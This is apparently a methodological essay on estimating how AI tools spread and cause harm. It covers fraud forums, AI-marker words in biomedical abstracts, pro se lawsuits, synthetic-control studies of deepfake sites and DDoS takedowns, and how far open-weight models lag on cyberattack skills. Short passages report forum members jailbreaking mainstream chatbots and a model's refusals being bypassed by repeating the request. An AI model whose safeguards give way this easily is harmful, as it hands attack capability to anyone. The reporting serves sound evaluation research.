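The 18-month lag is also weak evidence of delay. If three mentions fell at random in the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, all three would come after the first 18 months about one time in seven. Chance is less likely to explain the 27-month lag in the extraction stage, unless several of that stage's five mentions came from the same thread.

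A mention of AI may be only a joke or a question about something in the news. In the data-acquisition stage, posts that mentioned AI drew a median of 8 comments, against 4 for other posts, but in the capability stage they drew no more than usual. Sundriyal and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty. Since they count comments as well as posts, some of the growth in mentions may come from this extra curiosity. The count could also be too low, because the list of terms leaves out the word "AI" on its own.

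### Slow adoption or silence?

Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether fraudsters in the later stages have little use for AI, haven't adopted it yet, or don't discuss it in semi-public forums. The same question applies to the Cambridge study, because its main conclusion depends heavily on what people did not write.

Hughes and colleagues argue that forum members would have talked if AI had given them new technical abilities. Demonstrating them would have earned members a reputation, and sellers would have offered tools and tutorials, as they have for earlier techniques. Members openly explained how they used chatbots to fill spam websites and write e-books for sale, so they were not generally secretive about AI.

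But the study also gives good reasons to expect little forum discussion of the best methods. Developers of criminal scripts tend to sell them while they work and give them away once they have lost much of their effect, so a method may become widely visible only after it has become less effective. One forum member wrote in 2023 that the few people who succeed would never want to draw attention to themselves. Defenders have observed criminals experimenting with AI in corporate and consumer fraud, yet the forums contain little about it beyond speculation and news reports. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this activity is confined to more professional groups.

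A change in the number of posts is hard to interpret for the same reason. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the methods had begun to work, so people had less need to discuss them. In P = bD + A, this would mean that b, the signal from each user, fell as use became routine. Threads about chatbots without safeguards also declined, but probably because members had lost interest and were trying to jailbreak mainstream models instead. The two declines look alike on a chart, so researchers had to read the threads closely to suggest different causes.

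The forums are therefore better evidence about novices than about skilled groups. If AI had turned thousands of beginners into capable hackers, it is unlikely that nearly all of them would have kept quiet on forums where beginners go to learn and show off. A dozen skilled people could easily keep quiet, and many of them may never post on an open forum anyway. For Dread, researchers could check how long the execution community took to mention another tool that fraudsters are known to have used. If that also took 18 months, the lag would reflect how these people talk more than when they adopt tools.

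### Counting the words that language models favour

Researchers can avoid relying on what people say if they have a large public archive of what people produce that begins before the tool existed. Scientific papers provide such an archive. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. They took 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it.

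The excess is the observed share of abstracts containing a word minus the projected share. For "potential" it was 4.5 percentage points. Each AI-assisted abstract can add at most one to the number of abstracts containing the word, so at least 4.5 per cent of abstracts had help from AI, provided that nothing else made the word more popular. The real share could be much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts won't contain "potential". Counting abstracts with any of 222 rarer words raised the minimum to 11.1 per cent, and a separate list of ten common words gave 11.0 per cent.

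Words also come into fashion for other reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years as a placebo test. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess of more than one point. Some did during the pandemic, but nearly all of them were words for the subject of the research, such as "lockdown". A new disease or research topic can't easily explain the words that surged in 2024, because most were verbs and adjectives that suit any subject, such as "crucial".

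Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show how to raise the minimum further. In December 2025, 50 per cent of the abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 projected 33 per cent. The simple excess is 17 points. But in 33 per cent of abstracts the word would have been there anyway, so AI could add it only to the other 67 per cent. The general formula is:

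s = (q − h) / (a − h)

Here s is the share of abstracts written with AI, q is the observed share containing the word "these", h is the share that would contain it without AI, and a is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Nobody knows a, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a lower bound for s of 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 per cent. If only 70 per cent of AI-assisted abstracts contained "these", s would be 0.17 / 0.37, or about 46 per cent.

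The step from 17 to 25 per cent requires the extra assumption that authors who used AI would otherwise have written "these" as often as everyone else. If they would have used the word in only 20 per cent of their abstracts, the minimum is 0.17 / 0.80, or about 21 per cent. A lower rate is plausible because Holzwarth and colleagues found that authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words less before 2023, and that their papers now show the most AI use.

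### From a minimum to an estimate

To turn the minimum into an estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues combine so many marker words that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which brings *a* close to 1. They estimate that 31 per cent of abstracts in 2024 were AI-assisted, nearly three times the minimum that Kobak and colleagues found in a broader set of papers. By December 2025, their estimate is 68 per cent for abstracts and 89 per cent for full papers.

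The 89 per cent is the share of papers with signs of AI assistance anywhere in the main text, which could be as little as one polished paragraph. In random 255-word extracts, the December figure was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. None of these figures distinguishes correcting some grammar with a chatbot from having it write the section.

The estimates are also less exact than they look. For 2025 as a whole, the method gives 77 per cent of full papers worldwide, but 37 per cent for mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for the rest, even though a worldwide average can't be higher than both of its parts. Holzwarth and colleagues say some country estimates may be too low because they did not choose the best word list for each country.

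In simulations, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But simulations can't show whether scientists' own writing would have followed the projected trend for three years after 2022. People may pick up words from reading chatbot text, or avoid words that have become notorious. Surveys provide some outside support. In one from mid-2025, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

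Researchers can instead generate AI-written abstracts and measure *a* directly, but the answer then depends on the models and prompts they choose. Holzwarth and colleagues report that two studies did this for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35 per cent and 18 per cent.

### Hidden use by scientists in China

Excess words can also reveal use that people have reason to conceal. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so a count of its official users would include almost no one there. But Kobak and colleagues found an excess of more than 15 points in papers from China in the first half of 2024, as they did in papers from South Korea and Taiwan, where ChatGPT is available. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI assistance in 85 per cent of papers from South Korea, 82 per cent from China and 80 per cent from Taiwan. These similar levels suggest that the lack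 of official access did not keep Chinese scientists from using AI.

This is good evidence that Chinese scientists use language models heavily, but weaker evidence that they use ChatGPT. By 2025 they had capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek, and the marker words don't show which model was used. The 2024 papers are better evidence of ChatGPT use, because many were written months earlier, when there were fewer alternatives. But a co-author abroad or a paid editor could have used ChatGPT on a Chinese scientist's draft.

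Researchers can study papers years later and still see their authors' affiliations, whereas the search and Tor data from Italy's ban covered only the first week and could miss people who appeared to be in another country. But authors can remove traces of AI use from their text. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use AI as often as other authors but be better at noticing and deleting its odd phrases. The 28 per cent that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for British papers may therefore partly reflect careful editing.

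### Litigants without lawyers

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for traces of AI in American lawsuits. Excluding prisoners' petitions, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3 per cent of federal civil cases between late 2007 and ChatGPT's release, and 16.9 per cent from then until September 2025. Cohen-Sasson checked 12,842 of these plaintiffs' complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) for signs that AI had helped to write them. Each complaint was scored on three features that earlier research had linked to AI: sentences of similar length, words that language models use especially often, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints with a high enough combined score.

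Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so the study subtracts their share. The remaining increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote without a court's standard form.

As one check, Cohen-Sasson compared the share of flagged complaints in each quarter with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". The correlations were 0.936 and 0.944 but, like those between gun searches and background checks in 2019, they may show little more than that the series rose together. The study uses a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the values. Any two series that rise every quarter have a rank correlation of exactly 1, whatever they measure. Here is an invented example:

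| Quarter | Chatbot users (millions) | Increase | Flagged complaints | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 5% | – |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 6% | 1 |
| 3 | 240 | 40 | 9% | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 430 | 30 | 13% | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 170 | 14% | 1 |

The rank correlation between the number of users and flagged complaints is 1, yet flagged complaints grew most in the quarters when the number of users grew least. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of increases is −0.91. A stricter test would check whether the flagged share rose unusually fast in the same quarters as ChatGPT use. Cohen-Sasson does not report such a test, and with only 11 or 12 quarters it would have little statistical power.

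The same weakness affects the correlation of 0.991 between the number of ChatGPT users and Google searches, which Cohen-Sasson takes as a sign that both measure the public's adoption of AI.

The study's other checks are better. The share of freely written complaints in which all three features were strong rose from 2.1 per cent before ChatGPT to 8.3 per cent afterwards. Before ChatGPT, this share was 1.3 times what would be expected by chance if the features were unrelated, and afterwards it was 2.6 times. Separate drifts in writing style could make each feature more common, but wouldn't explain why the features increasingly occurred together. AI use would explain it, although an influx of more practised writers might too.

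Complaints on standard forms provide a partial control, since forms leave less room for a chatbot's prose. The increase there was 4.3 points, compared with 13.9 for freely written complaints. The two increases should have been closer if litigants' style had changed for some reason that affected both kinds equally. But forms also leave less room for a change in human style to show, so the comparison supports AI use as the explanation without proving it. The increase also appears with other cut-offs for the score, at 15.4 points with a looser one and 10.3 with a stricter one.

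The flagged complaints were more likely than the others to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79 per cent compared with 70). They also cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often (61 per cent of finished cases compared with 54). Traces of AI in a document show that someone probably used it, but they are weak evidence of whether it helped them get what they wanted.

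The traces also do not account for the whole rise in lawsuits. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the additional cases make up 35 per cent of the later total. Only 13.9 per cent of complaints had visible signs of AI, though this figure comes from just two categories of case. Either most AI-assisted complaints go undetected, or many of the additional plaintiffs went to court for reasons unrelated to AI.

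## How do researchers estimate what would have happened without the event?

People without lawyers filed more federal cases after ChatGPT's release than before, but these filings might have increased anyway. To estimate what would have happened without the event, researchers use data on the same measure from before it, comparison data that the event did not affect, or both.

### Extending the earlier trend

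The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend past the event, as Kobak and colleagues did with words in scientific abstracts and Studdert and colleagues did with handgun sales in California. It works best when the effect is large and appears quickly. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that estimates for later periods are harder to trust because other events keep affecting the data.

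Something else may also change at the same time as the event. *Synthetic Control, Synthetic Interventions, and COVID-19 spread* (Bayat, Morrin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city where infections fall after a lockdown because the weather has changed. Comparing the weeks before and after would make the lockdown appear to have caused the fall.

The researcher also has to choose the shape of the trend. Suppose a forum receives 100, 110, 121 and 133 posts in the four weeks before an event. A straight line and growth of 10 per cent a week both fit these figures well. But 23 weeks later, the straight line predicts about 385 posts and the constant growth rate about 1,190. If the forum then had 700 posts, the event would seem to have added about 315 posts according to the straight line, but removed about 490 according to the constant growth rate.

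### Comparing with one unaffected group

Researchers can use a group that the event did not reach to estimate what would have changed anyway. In a difference-in-differences comparison, they subtract the change in that group from the change in the affected group.

In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared countries that received an AI writing tool at different times. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The median petition in those three countries was 110 words long before the tool and grew by about 54 words relative to Australian petitions. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the wider use of ChatGPT.

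The comparison works only if the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Corpus and colleagues checked that they had done so before the tool arrived. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out something that happened only in Australia during those eleven weeks, such as a national vote that changed what people petitioned about. They therefore repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India added as comparison countries and got consistent results.

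Many events don't provide such a convenient comparison. Bayat and colleagues point out that cities with strict lockdowns may have had worse outbreaks to begin with, so comparing them with cities that had looser rules could make lockdowns look less effective than they were. Researchers also often choose the comparison informally. Abadie observes that they tend to justify it with a general claim that two places are alike, and someone who picked a different place might get a different answer.

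### How a synthetic control works

A synthetic control replaces the single comparison group with a weighted average of several unaffected series, which together form the donor pool. The table shows weekly posts on three forums in an invented example. An event between weeks 4 and 5 affects one forum but not the other two, P and Q.

| Week | Affected forum | Forum P | Forum Q | Synthetic control | Gap |
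|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 100 | 200 | 125 | 4 |
| 2 | 130 | 104 | 224 | 134 | −4 |
| 3 | 147 | 108 | 248 | 143 | 4 |
| 4 | 138 | 112 | 232 | 142 | −4 |
| 5 (after the event) | 165 | 110 | 250 | 145 | 20 |
| 6 | 180 | 120 | 240 | 150 | 30 |

The researcher begins by choosing the weights, using only the weeks before the event. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one, so with two donors there is only one number to find. If w is the weight on Q, the synthetic control S is:

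S = (1 − w)P + wQ

For each possible w, the researcher subtracts S from the affected forum's posts in weeks 1 to 4, squares the four differences and adds them up. The total is 64 when w is 0.25 and 210 when it is 0.20 or 0.30, so the best choice is 0.25, which leaves a weight of 0.75 for P.

The researcher then applies the same weights to the post counts of P and Q after the event. In week 5 this gives 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 250 = 145 posts. The affected forum had 165, so the estimated effect is 20 posts. In week 6 the estimated effect is 30 posts, so the average is 25 a week. A difference-in-differences comparison would have given 27.5 with P alone and 17.5 with Q alone.

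Abadie uses German reunification in 1990 as an example. West Germany's average income per head in the 1980s was $15,809. Austria, the most similar single country, had $14,817, and the average of 16 industrialised countries was $13,669. The figure was $15,802 for a mixture of 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent Netherlands. This mixture had also followed West Germany's income closely since 1960.

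The weights are public and usually fall on a few donors, so a reader who knows those countries can judge whether the mixture makes sense. The weights also don't depend on anything that happens after the event, so a researcher can publish them in advance, which removes the temptation to try different donors until the result looks interesting.

### What the method assumes

The synthetic control has to match the affected series closely before the event, preferably for a long time. It can't if the affected series is larger than every donor series, because a weighted average never exceeds its highest value. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor.

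A close fit can also happen by chance. With many donors, noisy data and only a few weeks to match, some combination of donors will probably follow the affected series in those weeks and then drift away from it. Abadie therefore recommends limiting the donor pool to series that resemble the affected one.

People must also not have reacted before the date the researcher sets for the event. If they might have, the researcher can move the date back to before anyone had reason to react. Backdating does not by itself bias the estimate, because the method calculates a separate gap for each week. Any added weeks in which nothing happened should show gaps near zero.

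The event must not affect the donor pool. In the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, for example, the estimate would have been too low if the news had also prompted people in other EU countries to search for VPNs. The most similar donors are often the most likely to be affected, since they tend to be neighbours, competitors or other parts of the same website. If the event affects every possible donor, researchers can't build a counterfactual from donors.

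Finally, a synthetic control assumes that nothing besides the event affects only the series being studied. It removes the effect of changes that the donors share, such as a holiday or a general rise in internet use. But if the affected forum also gets a better search function in week 5, the estimate of the event's effect will include any posts this brings in.

### Placebo tests

A series will drift somewhat from its synthetic control even without an event. To find out how much drift is normal, researchers run placebo tests. They pretend that the event happened to each donor in turn, build a synthetic control for that donor from the other series, and measure the gap between the two.

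Researchers divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. Comparing only the gaps after the event would be unfair, because a donor with a poor fit beforehand will usually have a large gap afterwards as well. In the example above, the average squared gap is 16 in weeks 1 to 4 and 650 in weeks 5 and 6, so the ratio is about 41.

The p-value is the share of all the series, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected series' ratio. If the affected series ranks first among 27, p is 1/27, or 0.037. The smallest possible p-value with N series is therefore 1/N. In the example N is 3, so p could not fall below 0.33 however much posts on the affected forum increased. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 20 series.

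A low p-value means the affected series departed unusually far from its forecast. It doesn't show what caused the departure, since anything else that happened to that series alone would also raise its rank.

### Deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used this method to study a law and a website's closure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after President Trump had indicated he would sign it. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider withdrew. Nobody has confirmed that the law caused the closure.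 The researchers treat the vote and the closure, which came a week apart, as a single event.

The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the event. They call two of them Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan, an anonymous message board. Each site divides its sexual content into categories, and the data cover 32 on Website A, 68 on Website B and 13 on 4chan. The researchers treated the categories most associated with deepfakes as affected and used the others on the same site as donors.

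On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. The final column shows the p-value and the rank it is based on.

| Category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Error ratio | p (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 79.1 | 0.037 (1st of 27) |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 0.037 (1st of 27) |
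| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 68.0 | 0.020 (1st of 51) |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 0.018 (1st of 56) |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 6.0 | 0.535 (23rd of 43) |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 27.1 | 0.167 (8th of 48) |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 0.100 (1st of 10) |

Over 23 weeks, Website A's gap adds up to about 17,000 posts, or 23 per cent of all posts in its deepfake category during the study period. The share is 15 per cent for 4chan and 5 per cent for Website B's AI category.

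Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value that ten series allow. But a series will rank first of ten by chance one time in ten, and having too few donors doesn't make that evidence stronger. Together, though, the results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If nothing had affected any of the seven series, the expected number of first places would be about 0.26, but five series ranked first.

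### Did the vote and the shutdown cause the rise?

Website A's deepfake category began to rise above its synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was plain by mid-April, before the House had voted. The researchers therefore moved the event date back to 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. With the earlier date, the average gap rose slightly, from 737.1 to 762.7 posts a week, and the error ratio rose from 79.1 to 634.9.

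Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign that the result is robust, even if they can't attribute its start to a single date. The gap does remain with a different starting date, but the check also counts against the House vote as the cause. Backdating added six weeks to the period after the event. If posts had risen only after the vote, the gaps in those weeks would have been near zero, and the average should have fallen to about 585. The error ratio probably rose so much because the pre-event fit no longer included the weeks when the series were already diverging.

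Users may have anticipated the American law, as the researchers suggest, or reacted to the British one. They could also have come from 4chan, which was offline from 14 to 25 April, although the outage can't explain a rise that began in March.

The gap could also have a gradual cause. In November and December, Website A's deepfake category had fewer posts than its synthetic control. A series that grows steadily faster than its donors will tend to start below its synthetic control and end above it even without an event, because the weights match its average level but miss its steeper slope. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would have made deepfakes easier to produce without much effect on the donor categories. Placebo tests can't detect this problem, since none of the donors had the same reason to grow. Backdating the event to January would have been a useful check,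 because a gap that opened then could hardly be due to enforcement in March or a vote in April.

The 4chan outage ended three days before the vote. Every board was offline, so the synthetic control dropped too, but the boards may not have recovered at the same speed. People who wanted an image made for them may have come back sooner than people who were only browsing. The requests board had also been below its synthetic control before the outage.

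The 4chan gap of 3,294 posts a week includes replies as well as opening posts, so it is not the number of extra requests. The average thread has about 12 posts. If threads kept their usual length, the increase was about 280 threads a week. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests board, 86.1 per cent asked for deepfakes, so roughly 240 of the extra threads would be requests for deepfakes.

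The Website B data depend on how users label their posts. The site had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" tag, so some of the growth may come from people starting to use it. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have avoided the "Celebrities" or "Fakes" tags once the law was in the news. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell by 64.8 a week compared with the synthetic control, equal to 63 per cent of the gain in the AI category, though this fall could be due to chance. The AI tag also covers images of invented people. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to the definition of a deepfake, and it showed no detectable change. The timing also raises doubts, because posts in the AI category dipped slightly until mid-June and only then rose sharply.

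The donor categories share users with the affected ones, which could bias the estimate. If people stopped posting ordinary celebrity pictures to post deepfakes instead, the synthetic control would fall and exaggerate the gap, while newcomers who posted in both would raise it and make the gap too small. The Act also covers real images, and some donor categories on Website A collect material from paid accounts, presumably not always with permission. If the law discouraged those posts, deepfakes would seem to increase even if their number had stayed the same.

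Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reply that donors on the same website are the most comparable available, and that Website B and 4chan showed no early divergence like Website A's. They accept that they can't separate the effects of the vote, the closure and the British rules, but they argue that such large and lasting gaps support a causal interpretation. Steadily improving software would also produce large and lasting gaps, so this last argument adds little.

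The study is stronger evidence that posting on these sites did not collapse, but it can't rule out some deterrence. If better software would have added 900 posts a week to Website A and the law deterred 163 of them, the gap would still be 737. The researchers also saw no sign that any of the three sites was removing material, so the results concern the passage of a law rather than its enforcement.

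### Displacement or growth?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another, which is displacement, and that there was net growth as well. To separate the two, a researcher has to know what the closed site lost:

change in the total = gains on other sites − losses on the closed site

The study measures some of the gains but has no weekly figures for MrDeepfakes. An earlier count found 48,734 posts over the site's seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Websites A and B together gained about 840 posts a week. If the event caused those gains and MrDeepfakes was still running at its average rate when it closed, the three sites' combined total rose by about 700 posts a week. If MrDeepfakes had grown to 1,000 posts a week by then, the total fell by about 160.

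Website A's gap in newly active contributors adds up to more than 2,500 over the 23 weeks, more than the total number of contributors MrDeepfakes ever had. Some people may be counted more than once, because anyone who returns after two months of silence counts as newly active again. Still, it would be surprising if most of the newcomers were contributors displaced from MrDeepfakes. They could instead be its former viewers, who must have been far more numerous and may have started posting once they had to look elsewhere, or they could have no connection with MrDeepfakes at all.

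The researchers support their claim of net growth by noting that each of the three sites had more activity in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. This shows that the sites are large, but they may already have been large before the event.

### Takedowns of denial-of-service-for-hire sites

Researchers studying another illicit market had the kind of data missing for MrDeepfakes. Some websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest of these services, about half of those then operating. For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and ran the page that the seized addresses then led to, so they could log every visit.

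The researchers used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, for the months before the seizure. Where the two sources overlapped, their correlation was 0.81. Similar estimates for MrDeepfakes might have given at least a rough idea of the audience it lost.

Twenty-five of the 48 services came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Some operators had prepared for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that within three days of a similar takedown in December 2018, one service's new address was among the million most popular websites. Its operator had registered the address six months earlier.

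Customers were slower to return. The seized addresses had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000 in the weeks after the 2022 takedown. Someone with only these figures might have concluded that demand had collapsed.

But Vu and colleagues also had four counts of the attacks themselves. Two came from networks of decoy servers, which record attackers' attempts to misuse them, and a third came from Netscout, a company that protects its customers against attacks. These three counted attacks regardless of which service had launched them. The fourth was the totals that the services published. The number of attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks, while visits to the returned services stayed low. The services' own totals suggest that smaller newcomers accounted for the recovery. Together, the attack counts and the data on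 visits are much better evidence of displacement than a rise on a few surviving sites would be.

The takedown's effect on the number of attacks is less certain. Every country was potentially affected, so Vu and colleagues had no obvious donors and instead projected the earlier trend and seasonal pattern. The police had acted just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. The data cover only two Christmases, and one of them followed the takedown. The table converts the researchers' model coefficients into percentages:

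| Count of attacks | After the December 2022 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, the attack type these services commonly sell | −16% | −18% |
| Services' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four counts, attacks fell about as much in 2021, when there was no takedown, as in 2022, when there was one. Because all four counts fell significantly in 2022 and only two did in 2021, Vu and colleagues think the takedown probably contributed, but they treat the measured fall as an upper bound on its effect. In May 2023, well away from Christmas, the FBI seized the addresses of 11 services. All of them returned, and none of the four counts changed significantly.

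## Why are AI shocks harder to measure than earlier ones?

Researchers who studied the 2022 takedown of denial-of-service sites had no unaffected country to compare with, but they could count attacks in four ways. After an AI release, researchers often have neither a comparison group nor a count of the harm. They also have to decide what counts as spread, because a dangerous capability can be available for months before anyone uses it to cause harm.

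### Availability, access and harm

The spread of an AI capability can mean any of three things. Availability is whether the public can obtain a model that has the capability. Access without effective safeguards is the number of people who can use the capability without a refusal, a filter or an account ban stopping them. Harmful use is the number of people who do damage with it, or the amount of damage they do.

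When a company releases a closed model, which people can use only through the company's service, availability may jump while unguarded access rises only a little, because the company blocks most dangerous requests. With an open-weight model, availability and unguarded access rise almost together, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Neither kind of release necessarily leads to harmful use.

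### How far open-weight models lag

The most common evidence on availability is the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match a level of capability that the best closed models had reached. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months, up from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no existing model was significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured, so it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

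The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, but the margins of error overlap so much that the 5 per cent rule might treat the two as level.

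Over the period, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model overall. Epoch compares this with the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore yield estimates of a four, six or eight-month lag.

Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies hold back some of their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though open-weight models may look worse in private tests because of faults at the companies that host them.

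The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, which set the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months.

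V4-Pro doesn't quite fit that range. On the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time, so it must have lagged by more than seven months on that test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

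A lag also compares open models with past closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release and was still well below the best closed ones. If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early August and early November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

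All of these estimates compare models, and none counts people. AISI's tests give some evidence about the second quantity, since safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but repeating the request was enough to get past the refusals. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Unguarded access was therefore cheap for anyone who wanted it, but the tests don't show how many people did, and download counts for altered models are a poor guide to that number.

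### When a release reaches every country at once

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 worldwide, as developers usually do with open-weight models. After such a release, it is hard to find unaffected donors for a synthetic control. Researchers can instead compare a series with its own earlier trend, but that may not reveal much.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, built an index of public interest in AI from monthly American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms between 2014 and 2023. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of terms that captured the most variation in the searches, 58.8 per cent, and used it as the index. They then looked for a change around the AI milestones of 2022, such as the release of the image generator DALL-E 2, and found no robust break when they compared the results with placebo dates.

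The public may still have reacted to the releases of 2022. Rafe and Das were testing whether the relationship between AI patents and searches had changed, not whether searches jumped. The index is also better suited to a broad trend than a sudden shock. It leaves out a second combination of terms, which accounts for 13.1 per cent of the variation and is where the later surge in searches about generative AI mainly shows up.

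The index has barely been checked against other evidence. Rafe and Das compared it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but from only three survey points. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 61 per cent of the time. Even a perfect match would show only that the index measures awareness.

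### When the news is also the launch

An AI release often attracts public attention and makes the technology available at the same time, whereas a mass shooting attracts attention without putting new guns in shops. So in P = bD + A, the attention effect A and the number of new users D jump on the same day, and the shape of the series can't show which one caused the change.

Mythos Preview is a partial example. Anthropic didn't offer it to the public, but on the day of the announcement it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major software organisations disclosed each month. The record before the announcement was about 490, and the count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

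Epoch attributes some of the increase to AI making vulnerabilities easier to find, but accepts that more people may also have started looking. An engineer who read about Mythos Preview and then found bugs by hand would have raised the count without any access to the model.

The date of the announcement is also a poor starting point. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the monthly totals for all organisations rose by 34 per cent between February and March, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners were already using the model by then, which may explain part of the increase. A researcher who treated March as an ordinary month would have set the baseline too high and underestimated the later effect.

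### When each user can do more

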